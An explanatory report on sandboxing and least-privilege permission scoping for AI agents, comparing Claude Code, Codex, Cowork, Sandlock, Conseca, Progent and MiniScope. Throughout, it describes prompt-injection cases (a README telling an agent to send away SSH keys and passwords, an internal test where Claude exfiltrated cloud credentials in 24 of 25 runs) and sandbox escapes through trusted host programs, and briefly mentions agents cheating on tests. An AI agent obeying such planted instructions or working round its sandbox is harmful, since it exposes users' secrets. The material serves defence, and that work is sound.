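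Qin and Xie found that the relevant part of a needed file was typically 27 lines, or 4.7% of the file. Even a permission that names exactly the right files would therefore let an agent read about twenty times as much text as it needs. The extra text hardly matters for source code, but it could matter for a long email archive stored as one file.

### Experiments that restrict access

A direct test would give the same agent access to a whole disk, then one project, then a few chosen files, and count the successful repairs each time. No such experiment seems to have been published, though several similar ones have.

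In the sufficiency check in *CONTEXTBENCH*, GPT-5 could often repair a program from a few hundred lines picked by people who knew the answer. This is good evidence that repairs don't inherently require broad reading, but the check doesn't measure the work of finding those lines.

Qin and Xie ran a pilot on 45 tasks that tested how well an agent finds the files it needs. The agent could only list folders, search and read, with at most 16 tool calls and about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of reading. Without a starting hint, it opened a needed file in 51% of tasks. Even when the researchers supplied needed files at the start, its final selection often included wrong files or omitted right ones. The pilot scored the agent's choice of files, not its repairs, and had no unrestricted group for comparison. Qin and Xie also describe SWE-Explore, a benchmark that limits how many lines an agent may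 select, and in which better exploration reportedly goes with better repairs.

Restricting the files agents can read can reduce cheating as well as prevent theft. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that showing agents only the files each step required cut their cheating rate from 6.5% to 4.1%.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on command-line tasks without administrator rights, with access to only a short list of websites and with most of the disk read-only. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone accounted for most of the fall. The agents could still read everything, so the result can't be applied directly to limits on reading.

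On the 50 tasks whose standard solution worked under the restrictions, success hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, where the standard solution broke and the agent had to find another way, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Blocked agents rarely gave up and instead spent time and money on workarounds, possibly in part because nobody had told them about the limits. A read restriction might similarly do little harm when it covers only irrelevant files and a lot when it hides something like `common`.

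### Personal and office files

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single software repositories. Benchmark agents typically work in a container that holds one project and no personal files, so their scores measure how well agents can repair code without access to a home folder. Because benchmark designers choose tasks whose answers are in the repository, the scores can't be used to estimate how often real work depends on something outside it.

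For personal files, *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. The researchers combined files from selected volunteers to create the computers of three invented people: a student, a legal executive and a financial analyst. They wrote 581 questions about the more than 2,000 files. Some questions are about facts, such as which course a set of notes belongs to, and others are about the owner's habits, preferences or plans.

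The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, correctly answered 63% of the factual questions and 48% of the others. On factual questions, it scored 90% with the legal executive's orderly documents but only 31% with the student's mix of media and social files. Many failures came after the search succeeded. When asked what the owner did each week for their health, the system found real health records but described the routine of the owner's pet. More access would not have prevented that mistake. But every system in the study had full access to the files, so the results don't show how well the systems would have performed with narrower access.

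The health question also shows that least privilege can permit broad access. A complete answer draws on calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails, so even a grant limited to what the agent needs would cover much of a person's private life. The discussion of user approval covers whether people would agree to share that much. Emails also contain text written by strangers, which may include planted instructions.

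## Confining an agent to chosen folders

A common way to narrow an agent's access is to pick some folders for it and block the rest of the disk. This requires a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can read, write or contact. A scoped mount is a folder that the sandbox makes visible, either read-only or writable. Somebody has to choose the folders, usually before anyone knows that a repair like the one in the payment example will need `common`.

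### How the operating system hides files

Programs find files through a single tree of folders, and a mount attaches a disk or folder to that tree. Linux normally shows every process the same mounts, but it can give a process a private set, called a mount namespace. Bubblewrap, a small launcher that Claude Code and Codex both use on Linux, starts from an empty tree, attaches only the folders listed on its command line and runs the requested command inside. If the list omits `~/.ssh`, the command can't find that folder. Bubblewrap can also attach a folder read-only, so programs can read its files but not change them.

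Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, adds an access check without changing the directory tree. A process gives the kernel a list of folders, with the kinds of access it will need in each, and asks the kernel to enforce that list. This does not require administrator rights because the process is only giving up access.

Seatbelt works similarly on macOS. A Seatbelt profile is a set of rules about files, network connections and starting other programs, and the kernel checks each operation against it. A profile can either forbid or allow everything except what it lists.

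According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, with Landlock as a fallback. On Linux it also uses seccomp to block chosen system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel.

A container combines several namespaces with its own copy of the system files, so a program inside it has access to a small, separate Linux installation and any folders the user mounts. The container still shares the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available for Claude Code. A virtual machine takes longer to start than a container, and the user still has to decide which folders to share with it.

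### One refused read

Suppose the payment agent obeys the README and asks to run `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which would print the developer's private key. The harness runs commands under Landlock, with rules that allow access only to the shop folder and the system's program folders.

The harness starts a helper process, which gives the kernel the Landlock rules and then replaces itself with a shell. The shell starts `cat`. When `cat` tries to open the key, the kernel checks the file's ordinary permissions, which allow the read because the process runs under the developer's account. Landlock then looks for a rule that permits reading, first for the file itself, then for `.ssh`, then for the home folder, and so on up to the top of the tree. It finds none, so the kernel returns an error instead of a file descriptor. `cat` prints "Permission denied", and the harness adds that message to the context.

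With bubblewrap, the attempt fails earlier with "No such file or directory", because the path doesn't exist inside the namespace. In both cases the key never reaches the model's context. A more persuasive README wouldn't change this, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on the model.

When a process starts another, the kernel gives the new process the same Landlock rules and the same mounts. A process can add Landlock restrictions but can't remove them. If the agent runs the payment test and an infected package loaded by the test launches a script, that script has the same limits as the shell.

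Only processes that start inside the sandbox inherit its restrictions. The developer's editor is already running outside it, with her full access. If a sandboxed process can get the editor to act for it, the kernel applies the editor's permissions, and the confused deputy problem returns.

### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

As of June 2026, Anthropic shipped Claude Code with its sandbox turned off. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the defaults once the user turns it on. Commands can read files and can write inside the workspace, but they can't make network connections.

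These limits apply to shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the host. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

A developer who wants to hide `.env.prod` therefore has to block both shell commands and Claude Code's file tools. If she adds the file to the sandbox's `denyRead` list, the kernel stops shell commands from opening it, but the Read tool still can. If she writes a Read deny rule in Claude Code's permissions, the harness applies it to the file tools and to commands it recognises, such as `cat`. Anthropic acknowledges that this rule alone would miss a Python script that opens the file or a recursive search that never names it. When the sandbox is on, however, Claude Code also copies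 Read deny rules into the sandbox's configuration, so the permission rule blocks both the file tools and shell commands.

An optional setting also lets her stop the file tools from reading anything outside the working folders, even in the mode that skips all approval prompts. However, the harness enforces this setting, not the kernel. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) criticises this kind of arrangement in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three similar agents. All four enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code can also bypass the check. The researchers leave out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, but Claude Code's file-tool rules also run inside the Claude Code process.

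Commands can run outside Claude Code's sandbox in two ways. By default, Claude can ask to run a command outside the sandbox, and a tired user may approve it. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator may want to block both, and Anthropic provides a setting for each.

For unattended work, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, an open-source package that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to any program. This also confines the file tools, MCP servers and hooks. Like the shell sandbox, however, the runtime restricts reads less than writes by default. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* lists the defaults as allowing all reads and denying all writes.

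### Why reading stays open

The sandbox follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule for writes, denying any that nobody has permitted. But it allows reads by default, so the user has to think of every sensitive location and block it.

The reason is mostly practical. To run one test, a computer reads the language's interpreter, shared libraries, security certificates, cached packages and several settings files, some of them in the home folder. Few developers could list them all. A test writes to far fewer places, so a short list of writable folders is less likely to break it than a short list of readable ones.

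Blocking an agent from reading the home folder takes some work. The configuration recommended in makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* denies reads throughout the home folder, except for listed paths. It also runs every `git` command outside the sandbox and allows all connections to local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. These allowances presumably keep everyday tools working, but they give some commands access that the sandbox would otherwise deny.

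If the agent's read access is unrestricted, the network limits determine whether the developer's tax records can leave her machine. Network access is off by default, but a developer may have to allow some for package downloads or a payment provider's test server. Anthropic warns that any setup with outbound network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why confinement matters even when the model is hard to fool. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like ordinary setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the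 theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials folder out of reach. The sandbox's default settings would have blocked the request but left the credentials folder readable.

### The 84% figure

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The reduction comes from a default setting that lets sandboxed commands run without asking the user, on the reasoning that the sandbox already limits the damage they can do.

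The figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted them or over what period. It is good evidence that a sandbox makes an agent more pleasant to use, but little evidence of how many thefts the sandbox prevents. A sandbox that leaves reads open may even hide some warning signs, because it silently runs a script that reads `~/.ssh`, which a user approving each command might have noticed. This loss is probably small, because people who see dozens of prompts stop reading them carefully, and fewer prompts may leave them more attention for the important ones.

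### Codex and Cowork

Codex makes similar choices. Its local versions default to no network access and writes limited to the active workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Reads are broader, but OpenAI offers a custom profile that confines them by denying the whole disk, then reopening the workspace and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* shows code for Codex's Landlock fallback that likewise makes the entire disk readable and the project folder writable.

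According to OpenAI, Codex refuses to run a command if macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, and on Linux it also refuses policies it can't support. However, OpenOxide reports that on Linux kernels too old to support Landlock, the fallback ran commands with weaker isolation and gave no warning.

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a stricter default for reading. It runs commands in a virtual machine that contains only two folders from the host's disk, the one the user selected and a `.claude` settings folder. Anthropic chose this because most Cowork users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so the boundary can't depend on their approval. A user can share the selected folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

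| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| What commands can read | Nearly everything the user can | Nearly everything the user can | The chosen folder and `.claude` |
| Where commands can write | The project folder | The project folder and temporary folders | The chosen folder, if shared as writable |
| Network | Blocked | Blocked | Approved domains only |
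| Outside the boundary | File tools, MCP servers, hooks | App connectors, MCP servers, browser tools | The agent loop, local MCP servers |

Cowork shows that a product can hide most of the disk by default, but this is harder for a coding agent. Cowork's virtual machine comes with its own system files and tools, so nobody has to work out which parts of the host a command will need. A coding agent normally has to use the developer's own compilers, package caches and settings, which are spread around the disk.

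Strict isolation also caused problems that led Anthropic to loosen the design. In the first version the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem, while the code Claude runs stays inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them have to communicate with other programs on the host. Companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

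### The payment test in a project-only mount

The developer could use a stricter sandbox than the default and mount only `~/work/shop` and the system's own tools. The agent would then be unable to see the SSH keys, the tax records or the other client's code. If it obeyed the README, it could still take `.env.prod`, which is inside the project.

The repair would also fail, because the shop loads its rounding function from `~/work/common`, which the sandbox now hides. When the agent runs the test, it gets a missing-library error instead of a total that is one cent off. An agent that doesn't know about the sandbox might conclude that `common` was never installed and write a replacement inside the shop. The test could then pass while the real function, which other projects also use, stays broken.

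Mounting the parent folder, `~/work`, would restore access to `common` but also expose the other client's code. Mounting `shop` and `common` and hiding `.env.prod` would be a closer fit. The table compares what a shell command could do in each case.

| Location | Default sandbox | Project-only mount | `shop` and `common`, with `.env.prod` hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and README in `~/work/shop` | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
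| `~/work/common` | Read | Nothing | Read and write |
| `~/work/shop/.env.prod` | Read and write | Read and write | Nothing |
| `~/.ssh` and `~/tax` | Read | Nothing | Nothing |
| `~/work/other-client` | Read | Nothing | Nothing |

In the default sandbox, the agent could find the fault but couldn't fix it from the shell, because `common` is outside the writable folder. It could still report the faulty line and propose a change, and the developer could decide whether to make `common` writable. A read-only mount of `common` would allow the same thing without exposing the rest of the disk.

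Hiding one file inside a visible folder takes some care. An example profile from OpenAI nearly meets the developer's needs, with an app folder, a shared library and a rule that denies `**/*.env`. But that pattern matches names that end in `.env`, so it would leave `.env.prod` readable. A sample configuration from Anthropic has separate rules for `.env` and `.env.*`, and the second would cover `.env.prod`. On Linux, Codex may also have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a user can limit how many folders deep it searches. A password file below that depth would presumably remain readable.

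If the developer has told Git to ignore `.env.prod`, as she should, a fresh clone of the repository won't contain the file, so mounting the clone avoids the need for patterns.

Symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, can bypass folder restrictions. If the shop contained a link to `common`, a harness that checked only the link's own path would treat the library as part of the project. It would also allow access through a planted link to `~/.ssh`. Anthropic advises resolving links before checking paths, and in Claude Code an allow rule has to match both the link and the file it leads to. Under bubblewrap, the link to `common` would not work unless `common` had its own mount.

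### Fixed rules and decisions at run time

A user has to set a mount list before a command starts, but some reasonable policies depend on what the command does. For example, installing packages requires a network connection, while running the tests afterwards usually doesn't. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that divides the work according to when each decision can be made.

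Sandlock uses the kernel's Landlock and seccomp features to enforce every rule that can be set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A separate supervisor process handles checks that depend on what happens at run time, such as where a connection is actually going or which program is about to start. The kernel pauses the sandboxed process until the supervisor responds. The program running the agent can supply its own code to help make these decisions, and that code could, for example, cut off the network when the tests begin.

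Sending everything to the supervisor would be slower and less secure. A program passes a file name to the kernel by pointing to a place in its own memory. If the supervisor read the name, approved it and let the call continue, another thread could replace the name before the kernel read it again. Wang and Zheng therefore leave path rules to Landlock. When the supervisor inspects the arguments of a new program, it first freezes every process that could alter them. It denies any operation it can't check safely.

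On a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and the command finished about 44 times faster than in a new Docker container. Over 200 commands, Sandlock adds about one second, while starting a new Docker container for each adds nearly a minute. This comparison somewhat overstates Sandlock's advantage, since a harness can keep one container open for a whole session. Redis, a database that makes many small requests to the kernel, handled 75,200 writes per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

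A short network message and its reply took 55 microseconds when the supervisor checked them, instead of 20. The added delay hardly matters for an agent that waits a second or more for its model to respond.

There is less evidence about security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, and Sandlock behaved correctly each time. The checks show that the rules work as written, but nobody was trying to defeat them. Wang's company develops Sandlock, and the paper recommends a virtual machine for hostile code from many different users.

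The supervisor can tighten a running command's access, but it can't add a folder that the command's Landlock rules exclude. If the payment test fails because `common` is hidden, the harness has to run it again with a wider policy, and someone or something has to decide whether that policy is justified.

### Files that outside programs trust

A sandbox limits the processes inside it, but the files they write stay on the disk after they finish. The developer's editor, Git tools and other programs read those files with her full access, and some project files specify commands for these programs to run.

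In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings showing how to exploit this and related weaknesses in four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report that in almost every case the agent wrote something it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it, loaded it or treated it as safe. The agent didn't need to break the sandbox directly. Other findings involved commands that a product classified as safe by name, background services that sandboxed processes could still contact, and a sandbox profile that allowed everything it didn't explicitly forbid.

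Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products, and OpenAI paid a bounty for one it rated high severity. A flaw affecting Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI has also been fixed. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious repository. Google did not patch the Antigravity flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

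Google's reason is rather weak for this kind of product, because developers open unfamiliar repositories all the time, often to find out whether the code is any good, and a sandbox is most useful when the code is hostile. Pillar sells software that monitors for these handoffs between agents and trusted programs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the other companies' fixes suggest that they took it seriously too.

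The harness can also be the trusted program. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a repository's contents run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command from them. It now waits for the user's answer before reading them.

One defence is to make the riskiest files read-only. Codex protects the `.git` and `.codex` folders inside a workspace, and Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to shell startup files, MCP configuration and the scripts that Git runs automatically. On macOS the runtime checks every write against this list. On Linux it identifies the protected paths only at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads during the session. A list can also miss a file that an editor extension treats as a command. A virtual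 machine doesn't solve this, because programs on the host still read the shared folder.

No list can protect against the source code, because the agent has to change it. After the payment agent repairs the rounding function, the developer will probably run the test in her own terminal, outside the sandbox, where anything the agent wrote will run with access to her whole account. She can read the changes first or keep running the project inside a sandbox. Sandlock can also hold a command's writes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them, so she can review the new files before her editor and other tools read them.

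## Working out permissions from the task

Someone has to choose which folders a sandbox exposes, but the developer with the failing payment test knew too little to choose well when she typed her request. Several research systems leave much of this choice to software. Typically, a language model or a smaller classifier predicts which permissions the task needs. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against those permissions and refuses any call that falls outside them, even if the agent is following a planted instruction.

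Companies usually give staff access by role, because changing permissions for every task would take too much administrative work. An agent's task arrives as text, which software can process in about a second. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this makes task-by-task permissions practical for agents and measures how well a classifier can set them.

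### A role ceiling, a classifier and forbidden combinations

Noyan designed the system for company agents that use tools such as email and databases. It has 15 permissions, including reading a database, making web requests and sending email outside the company. An agent gets a permission for a task only if three separate checks allow it.

The role ceiling is a fixed list of the permissions each department may use. The classifier predicts which permissions a task requires from its description. A short list of forbidden combinations then removes one permission from any dangerous pair. For example, an agent that can read the company database loses the ability to make web requests, unless it works for the data and analytics department, whose written duties include both.

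The data consists of 600 invented tasks for six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the fewest permissions that would suffice. An independent expert who relabelled tasks agreed almost completely with the original labels. The design and the tasks come from an earlier workshop paper by Noyan, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Noyan used 500 tasks to train RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run on its own computers, and kept the other 100 for testing. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. For comparison, Noyan gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the list of permissions and six worked examples.

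### What the exposure score counts

Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on its risk. The 15 weights add up to 31, so an agent that holds every permission all the time has an exposure of 31 points. On the held-out tasks, the role ceiling reduced exposure by 8.65 points on average, or 27.9%. Adding the fine-tuned classifier increased the reduction to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

The reduction looks large partly because it is measured against an agent with every permission. The role ceiling alone is closer to what companies already do, and the classifier removed 78% of the exposure that remained under it.

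The score also rises when the system withholds something the task needs. Reading the database has a weight of 3, so if the agent can't read a database its task requires, the system gets credit for removing 3 points even though the task fails. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. In Noyan's results, the classifier without the role ceiling removed 84.2% of the exposure, and the ceiling's extra 0.2 percentage points came entirely from two tasks in which it withheld a required permission.

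Noyan therefore also counts the tasks that lacked at least one required permission, which were 21% of tasks with the fine-tuned classifier and 11% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Before running the experiments, Noyan had decided that a deployable system should keep this figure below 10% and have an average precision of at least 90%, meaning that the task needs at least nine in ten of the permissions it grants. With only 100 test tasks, Haiku's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, so it might meet the first limit on a larger test, but the fine-tuned classifier almost certainly wouldn't.

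### Stricter and looser thresholds

The classifier scores each permission between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if its score reaches a threshold. If reading the database scores 0.6, the system grants it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Noyan tried six settings, most of them with higher thresholds for riskier permissions. The table shows four, from the loosest to the strictest. Excess access is the average weight of the permissions a task received but didn't need.

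| Thresholds (high, medium, low risk) | Fine-tuned classifier: excess access | Fine-tuned classifier: tasks missing a permission | Claude Haiku 4.5: excess access | Claude Haiku 4.5: tasks missing a permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 1.12 | 11% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |

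Moving from the loosest to the strictest setting cut the fine-tuned classifier's excess access by more than half, but raised the share of tasks missing a permission from 16% to 27%. Haiku gave more tasks the permissions they needed, but also granted more unneeded ones. Neither model met both of Noyan's limits at any setting.

Noyan argues that a security check should lean towards withholding permissions, because an attacker can exploit an unneeded permission but gains nothing from a missing one. This holds for a single task, but a user whose agent fails at every fifth task may well turn the check off, which would help an attacker a good deal.

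Noyan simulated replacing one of the predictions with a fixed rule, a list of approved recipients for external email. Average precision rose from 91.5% to 94%, and the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%.

The forbidden combinations changed nothing in the main test, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested them as a backstop by applying them directly to the role ceilings. They reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair and lost one only because their department's ceiling contained both. Noyan suggests enforcing these rules while the agent works, so that using one permission blocks the other, but has not tested this.

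### Rules about individual tool calls

Noyan's classifier decides whether an agent may send external email at all. A policy can also limit what each message contains and who receives it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes such a policy before the agent starts. The model uses the user's request and information that an attacker is unlikely to control. In the prototype, that information includes the date, the users' email addresses and the names of all files and folders, but not the contents of any file or message.

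For the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", Conseca lets the agent send email only from the user's account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. The agent can't delete anything. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can check, and ordinary code enforces the rules.

An agent with Conseca completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 office tasks, compared with 14.0 for the same agent with no policy. Some failures came from rules that denied a harmless step, such as creating an empty summary file before filling it. In a separate test, an employee emailed a request for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever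 the urgent emails requested. The result is promising, but it comes from one kind of attack and a small set of handmade tasks.

### Rules that change during the task

A Conseca policy stays the same until the task ends, whereas the rules in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can change as the agent learns more. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of available tools, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the rules might need an update. If so, it receives the result and proposes new rules.

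An SMT solver, a program that can check whether one set of logical conditions implies another, compares the proposed rules with the current ones. The change is a narrowing if the new rules allow no tool call that the current rules block. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The agent then learns that it must summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes an expansion to cover the inbox and Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an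 instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Permission to send email would be another expansion, so the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in how many tasks the agent completed. In this test Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver didn't prevent anything. The result mainly shows that the model wrote good rules. Without any updates, the initial rules reduced the share to 2.5%.

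The test provides less evidence about limiting what an agent reads, because Shi and colleagues let the agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout. This probably also helps explain why only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions. A system that controlled reading file by file would presumably have to approve more expansions.

### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids using a model to choose permissions. It relies on OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on someone's Gmail or Dropbox account without knowing the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each of which allows certain operations, such as listing or deleting messages. MiniScope treats one scope as broader than another if it allows all the same operations and more.

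The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope searches for the set of scopes that covers all of them with the smallest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always minimize the total. Suppose a plan needs operations a and b. One scope allows a and two other operations, a second allows b and two others, and a third allows a, b and two others. The first two scopes have a combined weight of 6, while the third covers the whole plan with a weight of 4. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route.

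MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can grant it for one operation, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope holds the user's real credentials without sharing them with the agent, and it checks every call before forwarding it, so the agent can't submit one plan and then carry out another that needs more access.

These steps added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked language models to pick the scopes for the same plans, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open-weight models 20% to 34%. When the models were wrong, they usually chose more access than the plan needed. Companies also request more access than they need. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, although its features needed only 32.

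There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. In the payment example, the agent could correct the rounding function in `common`, which requires permission to change that folder. Or it could adjust the total inside the shop, which requires permission to change the shop but only to read `common`. Neither set contains the other. A count of operations doesn't show that the first repair fixes the fault for every project while the second leaves it in `common`.

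### When the task text is poisoned

All of these systems rely on at least part of their input being trustworthy. A developer's own words are usually a safe basis for a policy, but people often paste other text into their requests, such as an error log or a customer's message. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant excessive permissions if an attacker can influence the task description. All 600 tasks in the dataset are legitimate, so the results don't show how often that would happen.

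One precaution is to set the limits before the agent opens anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a harness for coding agents in which a model predicts the access needed for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. The agent can later pass some of this access to helper agents. In the payment example, the README could not affect the limits because the model would set them before the agent opened the file.

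This precaution doesn't help if the attack is in the request itself. In the Anthropic test described earlier, an employee pasted in setup instructions that included a step to read Amazon credentials and send them away. A policy based faithfully on that request would allow both actions. A permanent rule against reading the credentials folder would still block the theft. Progent supports such rules, and the rules it derives from a task can't override them.

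Even file names can carry an attack. Conseca's prototype treats them as trusted, but a developer who installs a software package gets files whose names someone else chose. Tsai and Bagdasarian raise a similar concern about email addresses, which can be long enough to contain an instruction. A harness could leave out the names of files inside downloaded packages, but the policy would then be based on less information.

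MiniScope computes permissions from the agent's plan, which may already reflect a planted instruction. In that case, it finds the smallest set of permissions for the attacker's plan, and Zhu and colleagues rely on the user to notice. In their example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan needs permission to send and delete messages. The user refuses, and the task ends without the email being deleted or the reply being sent.

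An attacker can also target the updates a model makes to its permission rules during a task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that, in an earlier version of Progent, text planted in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen the rules. Shi and colleagues have since tested three attacks on the update step, including one that tells the model to permit whatever the attack needs. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even when every expansion of permissions was approved. But the tests used office tasks, where an instruction inside a document is often out of place. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes runtime policy checks as untested in software repositories. There, a model that updates the rules would have to accept a README's instructions for running the tests but reject its instructions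 for collecting diagnostics.

### Permissions coarser than a file

A correct prediction can still expose too much if the permission is broad. In Noyan's system, permission to read the database covers both harmless product lists and sensitive customer records. That permission accounted for 34% of the classifier's weighted excess access. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions, for instance into one for low-sensitivity data and one for high-sensitivity data, would help more than further work on the classifier.

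*Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OAuth scopes, which describe a kind of action but not its object. A scope might allow an agent to start bank transfers when the user asked for only one transfer, of a specific amount to a specific person. MiniScope has the same weakness, so it can't stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has already granted, such as sending a message to the wrong colleague.

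MiniScope's way of comparing scopes would be particularly unhelpful for files. It treats a scope for reading public calendar events as equivalent to one for reading the user's own events, because both allow the same operations. By the same logic, it would treat reading `~/work/common` as equivalent to reading `~/tax`, although the developer cares which folder is read.

Rules about arguments, like those in Conseca and Progent, can name individual paths. The model then has to predict which paths a task needs, which is harder than predicting that it will need to read files. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks in which a model states which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. The models left out access that the tasks required and granted access that the tasks didn't require. Giving the models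 more time to reason didn't fix this. A stricter or looser threshold can't correct both errors, because reducing one increases the other.

Rules about tool calls also can't cover all file access when one of the tools is a shell. A rule can allow the command that runs the payment test, but it can't specify which files the test opens, so the harness would also have to turn the predicted paths into sandbox rules.

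### The folder that the request never mentions

The developer's request doesn't mention `~/work/common`, whose relevance becomes clear only after the test runs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change for reasons like this. The table shows how each system would probably handle the repair if someone adapted it to a coding agent and applied its rules to shell commands too.

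| System | Access to `common` | The README's instruction to send away keys and passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | Included in a general permission to read and change files | Reading them is allowed, and sending them is blocked if the task has no permission for web requests |
| Conseca | Allowed only if the model guesses from the folder's name that the task needs it | Blocked, unless the policy allows those files and the outside address |
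| Progent | Blocked until someone approves an expansion | Blocked until someone approves an expansion |
| MiniScope | Requires a new plan and the user's consent | Requires a new plan and the user's consent, unless existing permissions already cover it |

Noyan's classifier grants permissions broad enough for the repair to succeed, but they also let the agent read the SSH keys and the tax records. Conseca could do better than its design suggests, because the list of file names would show the model that a folder called `common` sits next to the shop. But choosing that folder would be a guess, since the developer's disk might contain a dozen others with equally plausible names. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca can't predict actions that depend on data the agent hasn't read yet, and an error trace is that kind of data.

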